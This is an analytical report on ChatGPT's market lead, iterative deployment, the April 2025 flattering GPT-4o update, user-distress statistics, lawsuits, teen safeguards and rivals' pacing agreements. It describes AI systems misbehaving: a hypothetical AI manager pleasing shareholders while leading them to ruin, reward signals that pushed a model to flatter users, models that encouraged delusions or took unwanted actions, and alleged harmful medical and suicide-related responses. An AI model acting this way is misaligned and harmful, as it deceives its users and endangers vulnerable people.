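Critics object that the AI in this story is not really obedient. An AI manager that keeps its shareholders happy while leading them to their deaths has failed to do what they want, and a loyal one would warn them. On this view, the solution is still to align each system with its owner. But a board might understand the warning and continue anyway, because it expects its competitors to continue too.

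Another reply is that governments can adapt. A few large countries control most of the world's economy, already regulate companies and have so far avoided nuclear war. If honest AI advisers told these countries' leaders that unrestrained automation would kill everyone, those leaders would have the motive and the power to stop it. Critch considers a version of the story in which governments demand more information from automated companies. Some countries then loosen their rules to attract business, and the others either do the same or decline economically.

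A careful country could decline slowly enough to leave governments time to react, as long as nobody took its property by force. Suppose it reinvests 95 percent of its income and spends the rest on its people, while everyone else reinvests 99 percent. If wealth grows in proportion to reinvestment, the country will still have about 69 percent of its original share when the world economy has grown 10,000-fold.

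Merging the AI developers would not end this kind of competition, because companies that all rented the same AI could still compete to give it more control. A single developer could impose the same limits on all these companies, but it would do so only if the people who controlled it wanted to.

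## How large OpenAI's consumer lead is and what it gives the company

OpenAI has a large lead among consumers. *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (Mediasat, 2026) reports that ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users in early December 2026, and that over 100 million people paid for it through personal or business plans. Google's latest figure for its Gemini app, from July, was 950 million monthly users. The gap is wider than these figures suggest, because a monthly count includes people who open the app only once that month. Anthropic has disclosed about 40 million customers, without separating consumers from businesses.

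Estimates from 2026 put ChatGPT's market share anywhere from 31 to 81 percent. They differ mostly because they count different things.

### What each estimate counts

The market research firm Sensor Tower (2026) counts how many different people use each assistant through its app or website. By this measure, ChatGPT's market share first fell below half in March 2026. Business Standard gives the figures for May in 25 countries: 1.11 billion monthly users for ChatGPT (46.4 percent), 662 million for Gemini (27.7 percent) and 245 million for Claude (10.3 percent).

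These percentages are consistent only if Sensor Tower divided each assistant's users by the sum of all assistants' users, about 2.4 billion. Someone who uses both ChatGPT and Gemini counts twice in that sum, so the share of AI users who use ChatGPT must be higher than 46.4 percent. If the average user had 1.2 assistants, for example, the sum would represent about 2 billion people, and 56 percent of them would use ChatGPT.

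Momentic's *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026) uses Similarweb's estimates of website visits to compare seven chatbots, and gives ChatGPT 56.6 percent of their visits in October. The comparison leaves out phone apps, Meta's assistant inside its social networks and Chinese services such as Doubao. It also misses much of Gemini's use, which takes place on Android phones and in Google's office software.

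The highest estimate comes from Graphite, an agency that helps companies get noticed by search engines and chatbots. Graphite combined app sessions and website visits for six chatbots and estimated that ChatGPT had more than 81 percent of the total in September, or 61.35 billion of 76 billion sessions, according to EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026). Including app sessions explains nearly all of the difference from Momentic's figure. ChatGPT's website had about 5.9 billion visits that month, so roughly 90 percent of its sessions must have been in the app. Its share of app sessions alone works out to about 84 percent.

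App sessions and website visits are slightly different units. A website visit ends only after 30 minutes without activity, so three quick questions in half an hour count as one visit but might count as three app sessions. Graphite's chief executive acknowledged in the agency's earlier study, *AI Is Much Bigger Than You Think*, that he could not check the app data and that he has a financial interest in AI use looking large.

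The lowest estimate of ChatGPT's share is based on how many people open an app on a given day. By this measure, its share fell from 41.8 percent in January to 30.7 percent in September, according to data from the analytics firm Apptopia in Big Technology's *The Key Anthropic Numbers You Need To Know Ahead Of Its IPO*. These figures appear to cover only the United States, because the January figure is close to the 42 percent of American daily users that Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026) gives ChatGPT for February. The same report puts ChatGPT's worldwide share at 57 percent.

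ChatGPT's lead is larger when measured by usage than by number of users, because its users spend more time with it than Claude's or Gemini's users spend with those products. *State of AI 2026* (Huang, 2026) puts the average at about 215 minutes a month for ChatGPT, 120 for Claude and 100 for Gemini. The number of users is the better measure of how many people a change to ChatGPT would affect, while sessions and time are better measures of how much those people rely on it.

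### How the lead has changed

Website visits give the longest record on a single measure. This table uses Momentic's figures for the same seven chatbots.

| Share of website visits | May 2025 | Oct 2025 | Jan 2026 | Apr 2026 | July 2026 | Oct 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 79.0% | 73.1% | 64.5% | 54.7% | 55.3% | 56.6% |
| Gemini | 7.6% | 14.0% | 23.3% | 27.4% | 27.3% | 24.7% |
| Claude | 1.4% | 2.3% | 2.3% | 8.2% | 9.8% | 11.7% |
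| Four others | 12.0% | 10.5% | 9.9% | 9.7% | 7.5% | 6.9% |

ChatGPT's share reached its lowest point, 53.7 percent, in May 2026 and has recovered slightly since. The share had fallen mostly because Gemini and Claude grew, while ChatGPT's website stayed between 5.35 and 6.17 billion visits a month from July 2025 to October 2026. Sensor Tower's figures show the same pattern. ChatGPT gained about 60 million users between December 2025 and May 2026, but Gemini gained 129 million and Claude 185 million, so ChatGPT's share by this measure fell from 52.8 to 46.4 percent.

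Graphite found that ChatGPT's sessions began rising in July after being flat for a year. OpenAI's count of weekly users rose from 900 million in February to 1 billion at the end of August and 1.2 billion in the autumn, according to a table in IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026). The main exception to this growth is Apptopia's count of daily app users, in which ChatGPT's share in September was well below its January level.

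ChatGPT lost much of its lead between autumn 2025 and spring 2026, and has roughly held its position since. It still gets more than twice as many website visits as Gemini. But Claude's visits rose 24 percent in October after Anthropic released three models in quick succession, so ChatGPT's position may not stay stable.

### Many users, less money

In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic had $17 billion in revenue and OpenAI had about $10 billion. Their different accounting methods exaggerate the gap, but Anthropic probably still earned more, despite having far fewer users.

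Most of ChatGPT's users bring in very little. In March OpenAI (2026) said that businesses provided more than 40 percent of its revenue and would provide about half by the end of the year. If so, consumers paid at most $6 billion in the third quarter, or about $5 for each weekly user. In a report summarized in NDTV Profit's *ChatGPT Has A New Challenger* (2026), the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz estimates that only 4.5 percent of American consumers were paying for a personal subscription to ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude in August. ChatGPT had about three times as many of these subscribers as either rival. But the top tenth of spenders did about half of all consumer spending, much of it on programming and other work, where Claude is strong.

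OpenAI has started to earn money from people who don't subscribe. In *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), it announced that ChatGPT's advertising was earning $1 billion a year less than 200 days after it began. That is only about 2.5 percent of OpenAI's total revenue, for which the Financial Times reported an annual rate of more than $40 billion in August, according to Willison (2026).

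ChatGPT's popularity has little connection to which company has the best model, since its website traffic hardly changed as the top companies traded places on the leading benchmarks.

### Data from use

A lead in users could reinforce itself if it helped OpenAI build better products, which would attract more users. Data is the first of several sources of first-mover advantage in AI that Choi and colleagues discuss. Users' questions, corrections and preferences help a developer improve its model, especially on unusual requests its staff would not have thought of. If one user in 10 million asks a certain kind of question each week, a product with 1.2 billion users will receive it 120 times a week, and a product with 100 million users only ten times.

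Choi and colleagues cite the economists Hagiu and Wright, who argue that feedback from user data is a weaker advantage when rivals can get similar data or when a system soon learns most of what the data can teach it. The second condition applies most clearly to common questions, because a company with 100 million users already sees far more of them than it needs.

Anthropic's progress is stronger evidence that developers don't need data from consumers to reach the frontier in programming and similar work. Claude had 1.4 percent of website visits in May 2025, and Anthropic still built models that match or beat OpenAI's. Consumer data may matter more for things consumers notice, such as tone or the handling of everyday questions, which benchmarks hardly measure.

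Choi and colleagues also describe a feedback loop that does not depend on consumers, in which the company with the best internal models can use them to build the next ones faster.

### Habit and stored history

Habit is probably a larger advantage. More than 80 percent of chatbot users actively use just one, according to Apptopia data reported in Big Technology. Most of them came across ChatGPT first, and many have little reason to try another.

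Switching could also become harder, because an assistant that has learned someone's preferences and plans is more useful than a new one. In September 2026, OpenAI introduced personal agents called "dots". With permission, a dot can watch a user's email and calendar, sign in to websites with stored passwords and pay for purchases, though the user has to confirm each payment. Someone who leaves would have to set all of this up again and trust another company with it. So far, OpenAI offers dots only with paid plans, so fewer than one in ten of ChatGPT's weekly users can come to depend on them.

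There is also good evidence that people try other assistants. In January 2026, about a fifth of weekly ChatGPT web users also used Gemini in the same week, according to Andreessen Horowitz's data in The Decoder's *New Top 100 AI list shows a maturing market where ChatGPT leads*. This is consistent with Apptopia's finding that most people have one main chatbot, since a large majority can be loyal while a fifth know a rival well enough to switch quickly.

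People who try a second assistant seem to use the first only a little less. Sensor Tower found that Americans who installed Claude in early 2026 used ChatGPT about 5 percent less in the following month, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI's ChatGPT Become Fastest App To Reach 1 Billion Monthly Active Users* (2026). Apptopia later put the reduction at 13.5 percent. Some of these people may already have been losing interest in ChatGPT, so Claude may not have caused the whole reduction.

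Larger groups can leave when something prompts them. Claude's website visits more than doubled in March 2026, the month after the Pentagon deal that led many Americans to uninstall ChatGPT, and kept rising in April. ChatGPT's churn, the share of users who stop using it, rose from 12.7 percent in January to 14.5 percent in April, as OpenAI introduced advertisements. Business Standard suggests that the ads added to users' dissatisfaction, but the boycott took place in the same months, so their effects are hard to separate.

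### Apps and partners

ChatGPT's size also attracts other businesses. By early 2026 it offered more than 85 apps for travel, shopping, food and health, and its payment service works with American Express, Chase, Mastercard and Visa. Each partner makes ChatGPT more useful, which could bring in more users and then more partners. App stores gave smartphone makers this kind of advantage.

Andreessen Horowitz makes the same comparison, and expects the AI market to look more like smartphones, where two systems thrived, than web search, where one company took 90 percent of the market. The firm has a financial interest in OpenAI, since it helped lead the company's funding round in March.

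Partners can work with several assistants at once, or with none. Huang reports that more than 1.5 percent of visits to the websites of Walmart and Target come from AI assistants, which both retailers have connected to their shops. The share is lower for Amazon, which limits the assistants' access to its site and has its own shopping assistant, Rufus.

Google has built Gemini into its search engine, Gmail and Android, which people already use every day, and OpenAI can't easily copy that advantage. In India, where Android runs on more than 90 percent of smartphones, Gemini had 31.6 percent of users in May, compared with 27.7 percent worldwide. Google can also connect Gemini to a person's existing email and photos, so Gemini may have more information about a new user on the first day than ChatGPT gathers in months. According to The Next Web's *AI search is fragmenting, ageing and filling with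 ads*, 95 percent of ChatGPT users still use Google.

OpenAI calls its consumer business the "front door" for business customers, hoping that people who know ChatGPT from home will bring it to work. In Andreessen Horowitz's survey of 100 chief information officers, 78 percent said their companies used OpenAI's models in regular operation, and 44 percent said the same of Anthropic's. But 81 percent used three or more model families. Anthropic's higher revenue suggests that familiarity with ChatGPT may lead companies to use OpenAI's models without spending most of their AI budget on them.

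### Money for computing

OpenAI describes its business as a "flywheel" in which computing power produces better models, better models make better products, and better products bring in users and revenue to pay for more computing power. Investors seem persuaded. In March they committed $122 billion to OpenAI, valuing the company at $852 billion. Few companies could raise that much without a product that hundreds of millions of people use.

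The link between OpenAI's user numbers and its revenue is weak. Free users take up computing power with every question and bring in a little advertising money at most. If OpenAI cannot earn enough from them, a larger audience will leave it with less computing power for research. Anthropic has shown that a developer can pay for frontier models mainly by selling to businesses and programmers. It even earns more from each user of its phone app than OpenAI does, according to The Next Web's *Claude earns more revenue per user than ChatGPT, Sensor Tower finds*.

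### Whether the lead gives OpenAI room to be careful

A company with loyal users can release a new AI system late and lose little. Choi and colleagues' model supports this for a monopolist. In the earlier example, half of all systems are unsafe, tests are perfect, and a safe system earns 1 per period while an unsafe release costs 1.2. A monopolist can expect to earn 0.4 by releasing immediately and 0.5 by testing first, so it tests first.

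OpenAI has rivals, but the same arithmetic shows how much of its market share it would have to keep for waiting to be the better choice. Suppose that both systems are safe or neither is, that a rival releases immediately, and that a company's profits and liability are proportional to its market share. If the company also releases immediately and has a share m, its expected payoff is 0.4m. If it waits and ends up with a share s, its expected payoff is 0.5s. Waiting is better if s is more than 0.8m, meaning that the company loses less than a fifth of its share by waiting. A leader with 60 percent of the market would wait if it expected to end up with more than 48 percent.

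ChatGPT's users have been fairly loyal over short periods. Its share of website visits fell by almost a third, but this took nine months, from August 2025 to May 2026, and the number of visits hardly fell even when rivals had better models. OpenAI would probably lose few consumers over a delay of several weeks, but it might lose many over a delay of a year.

Revenue growth after a launch offers another way to estimate the cost of waiting. OpenAI's annualized revenue rose 35 percent between the start of July 2026, when it released GPT-5.6, and late August. That added about $10 billion a year, or $200 million a week. If the launch caused all of the increase, delaying the model by a month would have cost OpenAI almost $900 million, less than a tenth of its revenue for the quarter. The cost would have been higher if some customers had signed long contracts with a rival in the meantime.

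Others would reply that OpenAI is not secure. PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Approaches 1 Billion Weekly Active User Milestone* (2026) cites a forecast that the company would use up $25 billion in cash in 2026. OpenAI depends on investors who expect growth, but it reached 1 billion weekly users about seven months after its target of the end of 2025, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026). A leader in this position may treat each lost point of market share as a threat to its next round of funding. Altman's "code red" in December 2025 fits this account, since it came when ChatGPT was losing share to Gemini fastest.

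OpenAI's record does not fit either view neatly. In May 2024, it squeezed its tests of GPT-4o into about a week, even though its consumer lead was secure. Anthropic released its first iPhone app that same month, and Gemini did not become a serious competitor for consumers until much later. In 2026, with a much smaller share of the market, OpenAI held back a model that had taken unwanted actions. Models had become more dangerous by then, which may have mattered more than market share.

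OpenAI has also used its consumer lead to expand. It made dots available to ordinary subscribers less than three months after introducing them and temporarily raised the limits on their use. Agents are riskier than chatbots, but they make customers less likely to leave, so a developer worried about its market share has a strong reason to introduce them early.

The larger difficulty is that OpenAI's loyal users are consumers, while much of its competition is for business customers. The company has turned to businesses for growth, and most of them already use several developers' models and can move work to whichever is best. Since OpenAI sells related models to both groups, pressure from businesses can determine when a new model is ready, even if consumers would be willing to wait. OpenAI could delay a new model's release in ChatGPT while selling it to companies. That would protect ChatGPT's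 users but do little for people whom a business customer's agents might harm.

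## Lessons, harms and norms from mass use of ChatGPT

ChatGPT's users might tolerate later releases, but OpenAI argues that waiting can also reduce safety, because some faults appear only when the public uses a system. ChatGPT, with more than a billion weekly users, is the largest trial of this idea, and the users who reveal its faults are often harmed by them.

### The case for releasing early

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, a statement from early 2025, explains how the company came to this view. OpenAI once expected AGI to arrive in a sudden jump, in which case existing systems would teach developers little about the dangerous one. It therefore treated existing systems with more caution than their abilities seemed to deserve, and gives this as the reason it initially withheld GPT-2, an early text generator. It now expects a long series of systems, each more useful than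 the last, and thinks the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one.

Early release is also meant to give people outside OpenAI time to prepare. According to OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, a gradual transition lets people and institutions understand the technology, adapt the economy and introduce regulation "while the stakes are relatively low".

Public use can reveal faults that are too rare to show up reliably in tests. Suppose a fault seriously harms one user in 100,000. A trial with 50,000 people has only a 39 percent chance of including anyone it harms, and a developer would need about 300,000 people to raise that chance to 95 percent. Among 500 million users, the same fault would harm about 5,000 people, so the developer would probably find out, but only after many of them had been hurt.

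Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, accused the company of rewriting its own history in the 2025 statement. He argued that the text subtly favors releasing a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). This burden of proof is hardest to justify for dangers that tests often miss, because passing those tests is only weak evidence that the model is safe.

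ChatGPT's release gave society an early look at capable chatbots, but it also led Google to hurry and drew a great deal of money into the field. If public use reveals a danger a year earlier than tests would have, but the excitement it creates brings forward systems with that danger by 18 months, people have six months less to prepare. Nobody knows the real figures. OpenAI acknowledges that people disagree about the release, which it calls "a Rorschach test". Those who expected gradual progress saw a chance to learn, while those who expected a sudden jump saw a setback for safety.

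Some of the harm, such as a death, is also permanent, even though a company can withdraw a chatbot update in a day. OpenAI acknowledges that some future models may pose unacceptable risks. It says it might then test a model in a secure setting, limit it to trusted users, or release something the model has developed instead of the model itself. It also warns that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

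### The flattering update of April 2025

In late April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and the new version flattered users by praising almost any idea they had. It also confirmed their doubts, fed their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually detailed account of how this happened.

Part of the cause was a change in how OpenAI trained the model. In reinforcement learning, the model writes responses, the training process scores them using several "reward signals", and the model becomes more likely to produce responses that score well. These signals include whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes to memory and newer data. Each change looked good alone, but OpenAI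 believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

A hypothetical example shows how this can happen even if nobody wants the model to flatter users. Suppose an honest answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If the main signal counts for 80 percent of the total score and user ratings for the rest, the honest answer wins by 7.4 to 6.6. If the main signal counts for only 60 percent, the flattering answer wins by 7.2 to 6.8.

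OpenAI's checks before the launch did not stop the update. The new model did well on the company's standard test questions. Safety tests concentrated on malicious users, and no test required for release measured flattery, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI also gave the new model to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of people using the old one. The users with the new model seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers, however, said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI chose to rely on the favorable numbers over the testers' impressions, which it later called "the wrong call".

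The rollout began on Thursday, 24 April, and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see a problem. Late that night it changed the model's system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. By then users had complained widely, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025). OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* puts ChatGPT's weekly users at the time at about 500 million.

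This episode gives iterative deployment only partial support. Within days, public use confirmed a problem that the formal tests had missed, and OpenAI learned from it. But expert testers had noticed the problem before the public did, so the company could have avoided the launch by trusting them. A larger trial of the same kind would not have helped much either, because participants were rating the model on how much they liked it. Customers' preferences can push developers toward safer products, but in this case they favored a less safe one.

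Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, made a more general criticism, telling Fortune (2025) it was concerning that OpenAI had released a model whose goals so clearly differed from the ones the company wanted. The Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave, had a section against flattery, yet the company trained a model that broke those rules and released it to a large part of its audience.

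OpenAI then added tests for flattery to its release process and decided that problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality could block a launch, even if the measurements looked good. It promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, to let volunteers try some models first, and to announce even subtle updates. A slower rollout would also have helped, because sending the update to 1 percent of users first would have reached about 5 million people, surely enough for complaints to surface.

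Critics continued to say that GPT-4o was too agreeable after OpenAI restored the earlier version. OpenAI removed the model from the consumer app on 13 February 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*.

### Rare events among 800 million people

Dataconomy's *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts* (2025) reports that ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users by October 2025. At that size, a problem that affects one user in a thousand affects more than 800,000 people. That month, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated how many users showed signs of three kinds of distress. The last column gives the share of acceptable responses before and after an update to GPT-5, based on OpenAI's automated tests with deliberately difficult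 conversations.

| Signs in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | People per week, at 800 million users | Acceptable responses, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 77%, 91% |
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 27%, 92% |
| Possible heavy emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 50%, 97% |

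The 1.2 million figure in the first row doesn't measure how many people ChatGPT harmed. Many of these people would have had the same thoughts without ChatGPT, and some may have received good advice or a crisis line number from it. To estimate the harm, researchers would need to know how similar people fared without ChatGPT, which these figures don't show. Researchers also can't add up the weekly totals over a year, because that could count the same person many times.

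OpenAI points out that automatic detection of something so rare also produces many false alarms. Suppose the true rate is 0.10 percent, or 800,000 people, and the detector finds 80 percent of them, or 640,000. If it also wrongly flags only 0.07 percent of everyone else, that adds about 560,000 people. It would flag about 1.2 million people in total, nearly half of them by mistake, and miss 160,000 who were in danger.

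If ChatGPT responded badly to only 1 percent of the people in the first row, that would still be 12,000 people a week. OpenAI estimated that its update had reduced unsatisfactory responses in actual use by 65 percent for suicide and self-harm, and by about 80 percent for emotional reliance. Psychiatrists and psychologists who compared the new model with GPT-4o found a smaller improvement, of 39 to 52 percent. These experts agreed with one another about whether a response was good in only 71 to 77 percent of cases.

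The safeguards can also fail as a conversation goes on. In *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI said it was strengthening them for long conversations and looking for ways to carry a warning from one conversation to the next. By late October, it estimated that its latest models remained more than 95 percent reliable in a new set of long, difficult conversations. When it updated ChatGPT again in 2026, OpenAI still described danger that becomes clear only over time as a difficult problem.

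### What the lawsuits allege

In 2025 Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, took his own life. His parents, Matt and Maria, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had supported his most self-destructive thoughts. OpenAI denies the allegations and says that any harm it might be blamed for resulted at least partly from Adam's misuse of the product, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*.

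The San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) approved joint handling of twelve suits in February, including the Raines'. The lawyers who requested this describe several of ChatGPT's features as defects: its memory for intimate details, its humanlike displays of empathy, its flattery and the way it keeps conversations going. The cases were still at an early stage in August, when a judge appointed the plaintiffs' lead lawyers, as MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports.

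State governments have also sued OpenAI, Florida in June 2026 and eight more on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes the states' main charge as false advertising of safety. The states say that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe while the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and failed to discourage violence and suicide. They also accuse the company of rushing releases without enough testing. Iowa makes a separate claim about OpenAI's tests of autonomous agents, and the suits cite the Hugging Face intrusion.

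Some of the plaintiffs' lawyers blame competition directly. One, quoted by Tech Justice Law (2026), said that new suits over a teenager's death and two users' psychosis showed that "the AI arms race must be stopped". Competition could explain shortened testing, but it explains flattery less well, since a monopolist would also gain from customers who enjoyed talking to its product and came back every day.

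The suits could change how much developers have to pay for harm. In Choi and colleagues' model, such liability discourages hasty releases. OpenAI is contesting liability in a suit by victims of a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University and their families, who say ChatGPT helped the gunman. *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (Field, 2026) reports OpenAI's arguments that a chatbot isn't liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product in the legal sense. If courts accept that ChatGPT is not a product, plaintiffs will be unable to use defective-product laws. OpenAI was still asking for dismissal on 25 November, according to *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026).

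### New protections for teenagers

Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) describes a 120-day program of improvements that OpenAI announced in September 2025. ChatGPT would send some sensitive conversations to slower models that apply safety rules more consistently, and teenagers would get stronger protections. The largest change for minors came almost a year later, when OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) announced a separate version for people aged 13 to 17. Users get this version if they give an age in that range or if OpenAI's software estimates that they are under 18. The teen version should not use romantic language, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. Parents who link their accounts can set quiet hours and receive alerts in some high-risk situations.

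Outside testers found serious gaps within two months. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* rated the product an "Unacceptable Risk" after trying more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch. Its testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to parents, and no parent received an alert. Business Today's *ChatGPT for teens may not be as safe as parents think* reported that alerts did arrive for much older accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. Accounts registered to adults stayed in the adult version even when testers said they were 13, although OpenAI had promised to move such users automatically.

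The teen version seemed worse than its predecessor at responding to crises. Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* reports that three child psychiatrists picked out 201 prompts that called for a crisis response. ChatGPT gave a hotline number for 33 percent of them before the launch, and the teen version gave one for 23 percent. The share of responses that recommended a doctor or therapist fell from 68 to 58 percent.

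OpenAI told the Los Angeles Times (*ChatGPT’s teen safeguards failed to alert parents during suicide conversations, report finds*, 2026) that most of the testing may have happened before the parental controls were fully active. This could explain the missing alerts, since new links between accounts can take a few hours to work, but it does not explain why the chatbot itself recommended help less often. The institute gets part of its funding from the OpenAI Foundation, so it had no obvious financial reason to be harsh.

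OpenAI announced further changes on 30 October. It said the teen version would withhold practical information about weapons even from users who showed no violent intent, and that ChatGPT would give everyone less detail about past mass attacks. The company also said it had reported imminent violence to the authorities more than 200 times in the third quarter, according to Infobae's *OpenAI restringirá lo que ChatGPT responde a adolescentes sobre armas* (2026). It plans to publish its first regular report on such matters in early 2027. Until then, outsiders have little data to judge whether the protections work.

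### Smaller companies and larger failures

These suits don't show that a smaller chatbot company would be safer. Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters and companions, has far fewer users than ChatGPT, but it faced a wrongful death suit first. The Social Media Victims Law Center and Tech Justice Law filed that suit in October 2024 and describe it as the country's first wrongful death case against an AI company. About a year later, when they asked the San Francisco Superior Court to combine the ChatGPT cases, they had taken on six families with claims against Character.AI and eight cases against OpenAI.

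If Character.AI had a tenth of ChatGPT's users, six families' claims against it would be about seven times as many per user as the claims against OpenAI. This is a poor measure of danger, because the claims reflect which clients two law firms chose, and a companionship service may attract lonelier or younger people. But the comparison shows why the number of lawsuits against OpenAI can't be used to rank its safety. A company with a billion users will receive many complaints even if its product is safer than most.

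Whether one dominant product is more dangerous than ten smaller ones depends partly on how people weigh rare, very large failures. Suppose a billion people each use one chatbot, every company updates its chatbot monthly, and each update independently has a 5 percent chance of a serious fault that reaches all of that company's users.

| In one month | One product with 1 billion users | Ten products with 100 million users each |
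|---|---|---|
| Average number of people reached by a fault | 50 million | 50 million |
| Chance of at least one faulty update | 5% | 40% |
| Chance that faults reach at least 500 million people | 5% | less than 0.01% |

The average exposure is the same. With ten products, small failures are common and enormous ones almost never happen. Having ten products is better if harm grows faster than the number of people exposed, for example because an enormous failure overwhelms crisis lines or misleads most voters in the same week. People who distrust a faulty product can also switch to one of the other nine.

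A company with more users can discover a fault sooner, but total exposure by then may be no lower. Suppose one user in a million reports a fault each day and a company needs 50 reports to recognize it. A company with a billion users would need a little over an hour, and one with 100 million would need half a day. In both cases, exposure by then would equal 50 million people using the product for a day. If removing the fault takes a day, as it did with GPT-4o, that adds a day of exposure for a billion people at the larger company and 100 million at the smaller one. A dominant company therefore has more reason to release updates in stages and to practice withdrawing them.

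Ten companies may also make the same mistake. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, for example, they found that both companies had a model that encouraged apparent delusions. Having ten companies would not protect anyone if all ten updates failed together.

Regulators can supervise one dominant company more easily than many smaller ones. The Youth AI Safety Institute used more than 4,000 prompts to examine one product, so examining ten products the same way would take more than 40,000. When a regulator or court gets a dominant company to fix a problem, most users benefit at once. But the public then depends heavily on what that company chooses to measure and publish, and the company can afford better lawyers than a small one could.

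### How ChatGPT shapes the rules for other chatbots

The clearest example of wider influence is a California law that followed the Raines' lawsuit and binds OpenAI's competitors. The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 1119 on 10 September 2026, and that lawmakers named it Adam's Law after Adam Raine. The law takes effect in July 2027 and covers companion chatbots, which it defines broadly enough to include general assistants that can sustain a relationship and meet a user's social needs.

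ChatGPT's memory feature became a matter for lawmakers. After the flattery episode, OpenAI said that stored memories had made the problem worse in some cases. The lawsuits then described memory as a way of making users dependent. Adam's Law requires companies to turn off lasting memory for children by default, with some exceptions from the age of 16, and lets only a parent change the setting, according to National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements*. CBN's *After Teen's Death, California Passes 'Adam's Law' to Regulate AI Chatbots* notes that the Raines welcomed this provision in particular. For young users, the law therefore limits a feature that could make people reluctant to leave an assistant.

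The law also requires companies that allow child users to have a plan for conversations about suicide, including referrals to crisis services. ChatGPT already gave such referrals, though inconsistently, and OpenAI could have stopped giving them. The law makes them mandatory for both OpenAI and its rivals.

Age checks have a more mixed origin. OpenAI was estimating users' ages before Newsom signed the law, and it supported the bill. But Biometric Update's *California child-safety laws expand age checks to addictive feeds, AI chatbots* places the law among several in California that require age checks, including one for social media. Meta had accepted similar measures in a legal settlement, and California already had a law on companion chatbots. Lawmakers would probably have demanded age checks even if ChatGPT had never had them. OpenAI's support is also hard to interpret, because a company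 that has already built an age-estimation system loses less from such a rule than a competitor that has not.

Outsiders use OpenAI's published rules to judge the company. Adler used the Model Spec to show that the flattering GPT-4o had failed by OpenAI's own standard, and the Youth AI Safety Institute compared some of the teen version's answers with the rules for users under 18. Lawyers also use the Model Spec. The parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old woman with epilepsy, allege that GPT-4o planned her withdrawal from her medication over about 25 days and that she died days after her last dose. According to IBTimes UK, they note in their complaint that the Model Spec treats the ban on reproducing copyrighted text as a firm rule but gives its guidance on medical advice less authority. They argue that OpenAI knew how to write a stricter rule and chose not to. Cases like this may encourage other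 developers to set firmer limits, or to publish vaguer rules that are harder to use against them in court.

Users' expectations have changed along with how they use ChatGPT. In May 2025 OpenAI wrote that people were asking it for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier. It later said that more than 300 million people a week asked about health and wellness, and in January 2026 it introduced a separate health service. People who get used to asking ChatGPT for such advice may also ask other chatbots, including ones whose makers have not prepared for it. ChatGPT is only partly responsible for this habit, since people had already been asking search engines about their symptoms for years.

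Direct copying by rivals is harder to establish, because similar features may come from the same laws, customer demand or legal advice. OpenAI has made some copying easy by sharing tools. In November 2026 it offered selected organizations free use of software that detects images of child sexual abuse, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* (2026). Early partners using the software found the same number of abusive images while reviewing 48 percent fewer flagged images.

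The evidence is thinnest for advertising, which OpenAI began testing in ChatGPT in February 2026. Advertising gives a company a reason to prolong conversations, much as it gave social networks a reason to keep people scrolling, and the states' suits against OpenAI closely resemble their earlier suits against Meta. ChatGPT could make ads in a personal assistant seem normal, or it could give rivals a chance to attract users who dislike ads. A rival's decision about whether to run ads would not show which had happened. Google, for example, relied on advertising revenue long before ChatGPT existed, so it would have had its own reasons to put ads in Gemini.

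## Agreements among rivals to slow down

No American law limits how fast a company may make its AI models more capable. In 2026 the leading developers began discussing such limits themselves. They called the idea pacing, which means slowing but not halting gains in AI capability so that safety work can keep up. A developer that slows down alone may lose customers and its lead, so most of the proposals depend on rivals slowing down too.

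### Why more parties make it harder

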